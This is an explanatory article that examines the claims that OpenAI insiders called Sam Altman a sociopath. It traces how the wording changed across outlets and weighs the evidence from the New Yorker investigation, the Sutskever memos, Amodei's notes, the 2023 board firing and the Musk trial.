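# The reports that insiders called Sam Altman a sociopath

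## What did Futurism report about Sam Altman?

On 6 April 2026 the science and technology site Futurism published *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*, by Frank Landymore. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In everyday speech, a sociopath is someone without conscience or concern for others; psychiatrists do not use the word as a diagnosis. Landymore wrote that an OpenAI board member had alleged that Altman was literally a sociopath. He also wrote that numerous people in the technology industry saw Altman as a relentless liar who wants everyone to like him.

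Only two people in the article use the word "sociopath" or something close to it. One is an unnamed OpenAI board member, who described an "almost" sociopathic lack of concern about what deceiving people may lead to, a milder remark than Landymore's paraphrase. The other is Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who joined the first class of the startup incubator Y Combinator alongside Altman in 2005 and reportedly warned friends about him shortly before dying by suicide in 2013. Swartz was never an OpenAI insider, since he died two years before the company existed. The former OpenAI director Sue Yoon rejected the picture of Altman as a villain and thought he was deluding himself. These accounts give little support to the headline's use of the plural. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" when he testified in court a month later, as ABC7 News reported in *Musk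 v. Altman live updates*.

The rest of the Futurism article covers Altman's persuasiveness and allegations that he broke promises, chiefly to Microsoft, OpenAI's big early investor, and to Dario Amodei. Amodei was a senior figure at OpenAI who left over differences with Altman and now heads the rival company Anthropic. Landymore also mentions a civil suit in which Altman's sister accused him of sexually abusing her when she was a child. Altman, his mother and his brothers deny the accusation. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 20 October 2026 because she had not attended a medical examination, without ruling on the merits, as Engadget reported in *Judge tosses sexual abuse lawsuit from Sam Altman's sister*.

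### The New Yorker investigation

Landymore's article contains no original interviews and takes every quotation from the investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker the same day. Futurism used blunter wording but added no evidence, so anyone assessing the "sociopath" label has to assess the New Yorker investigation.

That article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", runs to 16,000 words. Its reporters are Ronan Farrow, an investigative reporter who contributes to the magazine, and Andrew Marantz, a staff writer there. They discussed it with the law professor Kate Klonick on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). In a thread on X, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that he had spent a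 year and a half on the subject, and that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously unpublished internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's.

The two most important sets of papers are Ilya Sutskever's memos and Amodei's private notes. In autumn 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled about 70 pages of memos for his fellow directors about Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. He drew on Slack messages and personnel documents. Amodei kept notes on his dealings with Altman while working at OpenAI. Both men had fallen out with Altman or were about to, but their records date from the time of the events, unlike most accounts of office quarrels.

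Farrow and Marantz described their reporting to the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They began with the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and he then returned to his job, which they call "the blip". By the end of fact-checking, they had spoken with Altman more than a dozen times. They also spent months investigating rumours about his private life that his business rivals were spreading, and Farrow said they found nothing to support them.

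People in Silicon Valley had wondered for years whether the Sutskever memos held a single damning fact. Marantz said there was "not one smoking gun", only many small, detailed episodes that together persuaded people like Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with AI. Farrow said a majority of the people they interviewed had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. He added that opinions varied widely, and that the reporters had also talked to many of Altman's defenders. Some critics saw little more than bad management, the sort that would worry an investor who cared only about profit. The most extreme feared that AI might kill everyone and used words like "Machiavellian" and "sociopathic". Farrow's own dealings with Altman inclined him to a less sinister reading, that Altman was a people pleaser who was starting to reckon with the consequences of the habit.

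The 100 interviews were with people close to Altman in some way, both friendly and hostile, so the figure is not a count of people who think he is a sociopath. Altman disputes several of the events in the New Yorker investigation and says he does not recall others. IBTimes UK noted that the investigation includes his denials and marks where accounts conflict.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX and Tesla, was a co-founder. According to Marantz, Altman had emailed Musk in May 2015 to propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Altman appealed to the fear that the technology might destroy humanity, and argued that people who put safety first should therefore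 build it before Google did. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put in $38 million in the early years. He left in 2018 and later started a competing company, xAI.

The pitch worked on scientists too. Farrow said that a nonprofit could not match Google's salaries, but it could tell recruits that they would be the good guys. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. This explains much of the later bitterness, since people who had taken a job because of a promise would care whether the man who made it meant it.

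Research on this scale costs far more than donors were likely to give, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise capital. Its founders tried to keep the investors from taking charge. When OpenAI announced the arrangement, it said the paperwork for investors and employees specified that the nonprofit retained control. The company capped investors' and employees' returns and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

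The result was a fast-growing business whose chief executive answered to a charity's board. An ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders, who would rarely want them to dismiss a successful chief executive. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the mission, and the independent ones owned no equity in the company. If they thought they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, they could remove him regardless of the effect on the company's value.

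Six people sat on the board in the autumn of 2023. Altman and Brockman, who chaired it, were two of them, and Sutskever was the third from inside the company. The three independent directors were:

- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.
- Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

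### The 2023 firing

Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner, also under oath, said the decision began in part when Sutskever approached her. In testimony carried by Newsday, she said the directors had talked among themselves about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was no single cause.

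On Friday 17 November 2023, the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) gave the reason in one sentence, stating that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit the company that evening.

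Its silence about examples hurt the board badly. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's finances, business, safety or security, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). Employees were left with an accusation of dishonesty and no examples to support it. Meanwhile, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered that it was very bad. Fortune (2026) described the exchange after lawyers produced it in court.

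Over the weekend Sutskever said Altman would not be coming back. Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's employees, between 700 and 800 people, signed a letter calling on the directors to resign. The employees threatened to move to Microsoft otherwise, Good Morning America (2023) reported from a copy of the letter. The same day Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the affair.

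By Tuesday, OpenAI had reached an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had joined the board, according to Raconteur's timeline. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, but D'Angelo stayed on.

The staff letter shows that Altman had enormous support inside the company, but not whether he had been candid with his board. The employees had not seen the Sutskever memos. They were choosing between a leader they knew and directors who would tell them almost nothing, with the future of their employer at stake.

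### The review and the trial

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the old directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

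WilmerHale was more critical of how the old board removed Altman. It found that the board had rushed, had not warned any key stakeholders, and had neither made a full inquiry nor given Altman a chance to respond. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not describe the conduct. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

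Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, has held 26% of a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% when the change took effect. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so a nonprofit board could legally dismiss Altman again, but the sums at stake have become very large. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as Mint reported in *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027.

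Several of the people in this story repeated their criticisms under oath a few weeks after the Futurism article. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman also testified. He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had handled his removal, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

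On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, so it did not have to choose between these accounts. The court dismissed his claims.

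## Who used the word, and what exactly did they say?

The board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman is "unconstrained by truth" and has two traits that hardly ever occur together. One is "a strong desire to please people, to be liked in any given interaction". The other is "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the possible consequences of deceiving someone. The full passage appears in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on John Gruber's technology blog, Daring Fireball.

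Here "sociopathic", softened by "almost", describes Altman's attitude to what happens after he deceives somebody. This is a serious charge against a chief executive, since it assumes that he deceives people, but it is narrower than calling him a sociopath, which is a judgment of the whole person.

In an interview for the podcast Decoder, published as The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that Altman attributes his difficulties to people-pleasing and an aversion to conflict. Altman admits that these caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, and says he has at least partly moved past them. OpenAI said that much of the New Yorker investigation rested on "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes sourced from people with clear agendas", according to PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s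 Trustworthiness*. The board member is anonymous, so readers cannot check whether that person has an agenda.

Decoder's host told Farrow that he had read the board member's sentence 500 times and could not imagine how anyone could want so badly to be liked and then not mind when people felt lied to. Farrow replied that most people freeze or check themselves when they notice they are contradicting an earlier assurance, and that he did not think Altman did. If Farrow is right, someone can have both traits because he tells each listener what that listener hopes to hear and is not troubled at the time that his promises conflict. He need not mean any harm, though the people who relied on the promises may not care whether he did.

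### A current or a former director?

News outlets disagree on whether the board member still sits on OpenAI's board. PetaPixel, a photography news site, wrote "former". The Blaze, a conservative news site, wrote of "current board members" in *Sam Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report* (2026). The New Yorker wrote only "the board member" in the sentence Daring Fireball reproduces.

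How much the remark matters depends on whether the speaker is a current or former director. A current director helps supervise Altman and could vote to dismiss him, so the remark would mean that someone with that power holds this view and has left him in place. A former director might be one of those who fired him in 2023 and lost their seats for it, or might have left on good terms years earlier. The speaker could be either, based on Farrow's comments on Decoder. He said that Altman's trustworthiness was an active concern within OpenAI's board, which suggests that he knew what some serving directors thought, but he also quoted a former board member.

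### Aaron Swartz's warning

The noun "sociopath" comes from Swartz. Not long before he died, he expressed concerns about Altman to several friends and told one of them, "You need to understand that Sam can never be trusted." He went on, "He is a sociopath. He would do anything."

Swartz's remark is far more sweeping than the board member's. It contains no "almost", it covers Altman's whole character, and "he would do anything" is a prediction about how far he would go. The passage gives no incident to support it. Swartz's view came from knowing Altman as a fellow founder, not from anything Altman did at OpenAI.

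The quotation is also secondhand. Swartz said the words to a friend, who presumably repeated them to Farrow and Marantz more than a decade later. A fact-checker can confirm that this is what the friend remembers, but Swartz is dead, so nobody can ask him whether he said "sociopath", whether he meant it literally, or whether he had just argued with Altman. The friend is not publicly named, so readers cannot judge how close the friend was to Swartz or how the friend gets on with Altman. People do remember striking words, such as "sociopath" used about someone they know, but exact sentences are harder to remember for that long.

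Gruber, who knew Swartz "fairly well", comes closest to an outside character witness for Swartz. He wrote on Daring Fireball that the warning was new reporting as far as he knew, and that Swartz's opinion carried significant weight with him. He knew of no one who claimed that Swartz had ever lied, though he conceded that Swartz exaggerated.

Gruber's testimony makes it more likely that Swartz sincerely distrusted Altman, but "sociopath" could easily have been an angry overstatement. Gruber does not say that he heard the warning himself, and no other friend of Swartz appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed it. Gruber's own view of Altman was milder than Swartz's. He thought the New Yorker investigation had produced no conclusive evidence on whether Altman was generally honest, but he considered it unambiguous that Altman was "not a man of great integrity".

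OpenAI's complaint about people with agendas applies only weakly to Swartz, who had no stake in the company because it did not yet exist when he spoke. It could apply to the friend, who spoke to the reporters when Altman was famous and had many enemies.

### How many people used it?

The New Yorker introduces Swartz by noting that the board member "was not the only person who, unprompted, used the word 'sociopathic'". Swartz is an odd example because he used the noun, and he had died more than a decade before the reporters began work, so they could not have prompted him. The sentence makes more sense if other people also volunteered the adjective, though the passage names no such people and gives no number.

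Farrow has since talked as though several people used the word. On Decoder he said that sources were very wary of going on the record when the reporting began, but that by the end "you have board members saying things like, 'He's a pathological liar. He's a sociopath.'" This is stronger than the published quotation, which came from one director and did not use the noun "sociopath." Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, a write-up of another interview with him, likewise says that "multiple sources" used the term "sociopath" unprompted.

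There are two plausible explanations. Other directors may have used the noun in interviews that were never published. Farrow said on the same podcast that the article left some material out, and that where Altman persuaded him that a detail, even a true one, could be sensationalist, he had leaned towards keeping the piece measured. He might well have cut a second and third "sociopath" for that reason. Or he may have been paraphrasing on the podcast. People use "things like" to introduce a paraphrase, and someone summing up 18 months of interviews aloud is likely to shorten "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" to "sociopath". Until he or the directors publish more, the printed quotation is the better guide to what a director said.

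The word "unprompted" matters because a yes to a reporter's question "Would you call him a sociopath?" would be worth very little. But people can volunteer the same word without having reached it independently. Silicon Valley's executives and investors talk to one another, and Farrow described how unsupported rumours about Altman's private life circulated among them at parties and conferences as things that "everybody knows". A label can spread in the same way, so three people calling him "sociopathic" would be better evidence if each had arrived at the word alone than if they had all heard it from the same person.

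"Liar" was much more common than "sociopath". When Remnick suggested in the WNYC Studios interview that people used this word for Altman, Farrow answered "by many, many people", and added that many sources had separately used the phrase "pathological liar". Most of the harsh testimony is therefore about Altman's honesty, and only a few of the people who call him dishonest are known to have also called him sociopathic.

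### How the wording changed

In his Futurism article, Landymore followed the claim about a literal "sociopath" with a paragraph quoting the board member's words, including "almost". He then wrote that Swartz had used "similar language", though of the two, only Swartz is quoted using the noun "sociopath".

NonZero Newsletter mentioned the remark in passing while arguing that the decision to release dangerous AI systems should not rest with whoever runs the company that builds them. In *Investigativjournalist über Sam Altman*, the German daily taz put the phrase to Farrow in a question. The Italian online newspaper Il Post left the word out of the headline and subtitle of *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026), a title that means "Not even the people who work with Sam Altman trust him".

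| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The board member, in the New Yorker | "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" | The original |
| Futurism | A literal "sociopath" | Adjective becomes noun; "literal" replaces "almost" |
| The Blaze, headline | "described as 'sociopath' by board member" | Adjective becomes noun; "almost" disappears |
| Katie Couric Media | "multiple sources used the term 'sociopath' unprompted" | Noun, credited to several people |
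| NonZero Newsletter | One acquaintance called him a "sociopath" | Noun, credited to one person, which fits Swartz |
| taz | "Almost sociopathic indifference" to the consequences of deception (translated) | Keeps "almost"; credits the description to Farrow |
| PetaPixel | "no issue with screwing people over" | Paraphrase without the word |
| Il Post, subtitle | "Chronic liar" (translated) | Lying only |
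| IBTimes UK, headline | "Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy" | Lying and manipulation only |

Futurism and The Blaze both attributed Swartz's word, "sociopath," to the board member. This put the bluntest word in the story in the mouth of the person with the most authority to judge Altman's conduct at OpenAI. An accurate headline would have been less striking, because it would have had to rely on either a board member who said "almost" or a programmer who died before OpenAI existed.

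The Blaze prints both quotations correctly a few paragraphs into its article, and it also reports the view of anonymous colleagues that Sutskever and similar critics simply wanted Altman's job. A reader of the full article could work out who had said what, but someone who saw only the headline would think an OpenAI director had called Altman a sociopath, which the published quotation does not support.

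The error in taz is subtler. Its interviewer kept the "almost" but told Farrow that he himself had described Altman this way. Farrow didn't correct the attribution and went straight on to the dangers of AI-enabled warfare and deepfakes. A reader could easily take this for agreement, although Farrow had reported the phrase as somebody else's opinion.

PetaPixel reported another remark less cautiously than it was made. A senior Microsoft executive told the New Yorker there was "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff, who ran a vast Ponzi scheme, or Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. PetaPixel reported this as a suggestion that Altman "could" be remembered that way, which is accurate but omits that the executive called the chance small.

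### "Sociopaths" as an insult

By the autumn, commentators were using the word for AI executives in general. On 4 October 2026 Politico published an interview in which Altman explained how OpenAI differed from Anthropic. He said that his company, unlike some of the stricter AI safety people, believed that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He linked this to his preference for lighter regulation, which would mean some bad things happening while society worked out how to become resilient.

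Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, collected the reactions. The commentator Wajahat Ali wrote, "We have to crush these sociopaths." Josh Marshall, who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, called for a political movement against what he called "arrogant and sociopathic bullshit". The Tennessee Holler wrote on social media of "sociopath elitist tech fascists".

These remarks express disgust at a policy position and are not evidence about Altman's personality. The writers were reacting to a published interview that anyone could read, and two of the three applied the word to a whole class of people. One can find the position callous, but governments also accept some harm in exchange for a technology's benefits when they license a drug or build a motorway, and nobody infers a personality disorder from that. Joshua Topolsky, a co-founder of The Verge, rejected Altman's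 argument outright without using the word. Adam Carlson, who founded the polling firm Zenith Polls, complained more specifically that Altman talked of accepting bad things without saying exactly what he meant.

A few days after the New Yorker investigation appeared, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, taz reported. Altman called the article inflammatory. Farrow told taz that Altman later apologised publicly for using that word, and that the man had made extremist statements against AI before the article came out. That timing suggests the article did not cause the man's hostility, though it may still have influenced him.

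### What Farrow thinks of the label

Farrow, who has spent more time on the question than anyone who repeated the word, does not adopt it. In the WNYC Studios interview, he mentioned "sociopathic" as one of the critics' "extreme terms". He acknowledged that some people in Silicon Valley regard Altman as a villain, but said he did not come away from the reporting thinking so himself. He called Altman a complicated character who often believes what he says when he says it. Marantz said he really agreed. Their view is close to that of Yoon, the former director who thought Altman was deluding himself.

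Farrow said that Altman told different people different things, according to what each wanted to hear. He thought it very likely that Altman's aversion to conflict was real, but said it did not explain the behaviour away, because Altman did this to an extraordinary extent and it affected both his businesses and the world.

One of his observations is close to the board member's remark. He told Altman that he would be devastated if so many former colleagues called him a pathological liar, and asked how Altman lived with it. He said on Decoder that the answers struck him as "West Coast platitudes", such as a liking for breath work, and that he saw little sign of the painful self-examination he would have expected.

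Altman may have felt more distress than he showed. Chief executives have good reason to hide distress from investigative reporters, and Altman had given Farrow a reason of his own. When the reporters asked about a homophobic attack he had suffered as a teenager, he was reluctant to discuss it because he thought people would see him as manipulative and playing for sympathy. The same worry may have led him to hide other feelings.

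## What conduct do the insiders describe?

Insiders mostly describe Altman telling people things that a document or a colleague later contradicted. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the "pattern of behavior" behind the 2023 firing related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and said the directors had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Altman testified that he did not agree with them.

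### Safety approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the deployment safety board, that reviewed new models before release. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's view that there is no clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety and that the panel's work became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The independent directors had jobs elsewhere and could hardly test models themselves, so they depended on accurate reports of what the panel had decided.

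In December 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. In the thread that IBTimes UK quoted, Farrow similarly wrote that Toner asked for documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

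The panel's records could show that Altman's statement was false, but not that he knew it was. Someone may have told him that all three features had passed. Toner, who voted to dismiss him, said in a 2024 interview that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In court, Altman answered in general terms, attributing the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

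The directors learned of another problem by accident, when an employee took McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of OpenAI's technology there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this passage from the New Yorker investigation, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". The New Yorker passage calls the product an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey and thezvi call it GPT-4. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led to the firing.

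Microsoft released the model, so the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about the release. Whether he was hiding it depends on how much he knew when he briefed the directors and how serious he thought it was. Both are harder to establish than whether a panel approved a feature.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, and names Jason Kwon as the head of the legal department. Murati checked with Kwon, and his position differed from what Altman had told her. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that when a lawyer asked her whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no".

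This is stronger evidence than the story about the three enhancements. A named witness described under oath a conversation she had taken part in, and she had asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman claimed to be passing on. Altman may still have misunderstood Kwon. He told the court that he disagreed with the witnesses, including Murati, who had accused him of lying or misleading them.

It is less clear that anyone skipped the review. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Murati said she sent the model through the panel anyway. If so, Altman's statement did no damage, but only because she did not rely on it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept the conduct Molo alleged even if the model proved safe.

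### The Sutskever memos

Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in the memos he wrote for the independent directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. On 1 October 2025, lawyers in the Musk case questioned Sutskever about the memos under oath. Much of his testimony is public in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

According to the transcript, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a similar one criticising Brockman. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* described a 52-page document, while IBTimes UK reported about 70 pages of memos. The larger figure covers both memos, so the one about Brockman would be roughly 18 pages long.

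Republic World also reported in its headline that Sutskever spent a year building the dossier. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and either they or D'Angelo alone then asked him for supporting screenshots. So although his concerns went back at least a year, he may have assembled the memo in much less time.

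On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying consistently, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

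Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said he included them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". This can work well when the pieces come from different people, but when one person supplies nearly all of them, an error or a grudge on her part would affect the whole memo.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo asking whom he had consulted. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. As far as he knew, he had not spoken to Peter Welinder either, though he had listed him as a witness. Asked why he had not approached any of the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they did.

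Sutskever said that at the time he thought he knew whether Altman had supported sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety panel, but in hindsight he realised he had not known. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But he did not withdraw the accusation. He told Eddy he had since learned no facts that changed his view, and he confirmed the memo's wording at the trial seven months later, Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

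One episode in the memo did not depend on Murati, because Sutskever was reporting what Altman had said to him. He said Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever did not answer. An executive who gives two people conflicting assurances may be deceiving at least one of them, or may be undecided.

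Murati had put some of her complaints in writing long before the firing. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field described a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. She also complained that he often told her both that an area or person was failing and that he might be wrong because he did not know what was going on, which seemed to conflict.

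That document shows that Murati had her grievances before Altman's dismissal was being considered. It is much milder than Sutskever's memo. She described a disorganised boss who went around his executives, and testified that her criticism was "completely management related". According to Robertson and colleagues, she said the problems continued after Altman's return, when he put off decisions, avoided controversial ones altogether and told people what they wanted to hear.

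### What the directors say they did not know

Toner said that OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter when the company launched it in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who was also a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. This was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised internally. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much, and she concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

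Based on the testimony of two directors, it is fairly safe to say that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch, but Altman's reason for not telling them is less clear. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and he may not have thought the directors had to be told first. They would presumably have said that this was for them to decide.

The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he did not benefit from it. At the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without disclosing an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Records can establish what he owned in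 both cases, so the dispute is mainly about whether his words gave a fair impression.

The board was more alarmed to discover that, early in OpenAI's history, Altman had agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to become chief executive and to resign if the other two ever thought it necessary. The New Yorker presented this as a secret bargain that gave him the title. Altman disputed that description and said he took the job only because he was asked. Brockman said Altman had volunteered the promise and called it "purely altruistic". But all three men confirmed that the pact existed, as thezvi notes. Such confirmation is unusual among these episodes.

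Altman was accused of resisting oversight, yet the directors also objected to his promise to step down. He had privately offered two of his colleagues the power to remove him as chief executive, and the directors said that power belonged to them.

The last quarrel before the firing began after Toner co-published a paper in October 2023 that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Hetzner reported that she accused Altman of then lying to other directors to get her removed. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the lie was Altman's claim to another director that McCauley intended to remove Toner.

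Altman had understandable reasons for wanting Toner gone. Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman weeks later, said in his deposition that publishing the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing her. The allegation is that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. McCauley is a good witness on whether that was true, because she knew what she intended, but the director who heard the claim is a better witness on what Altman said.

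Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that all the directors who joined after his firing and return had received oral briefings on WilmerHale's investigation. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in the passage thezvi quotes. Altman said only that he believed it, so he could have been mistaken without lying, and the accuser's anonymity makes the accusation hard to assess further.

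### The Amodei notes

Amodei's notes cover an earlier period, before he left OpenAI in 2020. The most important entry concerns Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019. The "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-minded project and help it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The clause was meant to prevent a race in which rivals neglected safety to win.

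Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The first was to preserve the charter clause promising that OpenAI would join forces with a safer rival, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, including one with a safer rival. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

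When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

The contract can establish whether Microsoft had a veto, but not what Altman said about it. The evidence for what he said is Amodei's notes, which are better than a memory from seven years later but were written by one side of an argument. The colleague could help, but so far nobody has publicly identified that person. It would also be strange for Altman to knowingly deny a provision that Amodei could read out to him. He may not have known what was in a long contract, or may have been disputing what the provision meant. But if Amodei's account is right, Altman kept denying it after hearing the text.

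Months later, Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, into a meeting. According to the notes, he told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela "lost it" and brought in the executive, who denied saying this. Altman then denied making the claim, and Daniela replied, "You just said that."

In this story, the accusation and the executive's denial come from Amodei's notes. Altman's own denial comes from a person "briefed on the exchange", in the wording thezvi quotes, which suggests someone who was not in the room. But Farrow attributed it on the radio to "someone there", according to WNYC Studios. Altman remembers the meeting somewhat differently and says he accused the pair only of "political behavior".

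Sutskever's deposition gives that charge some support. He wrote in his memo that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. So there seems to have been some office politics, but demanding a colleague's dismissal is not a coup against the chief executive.

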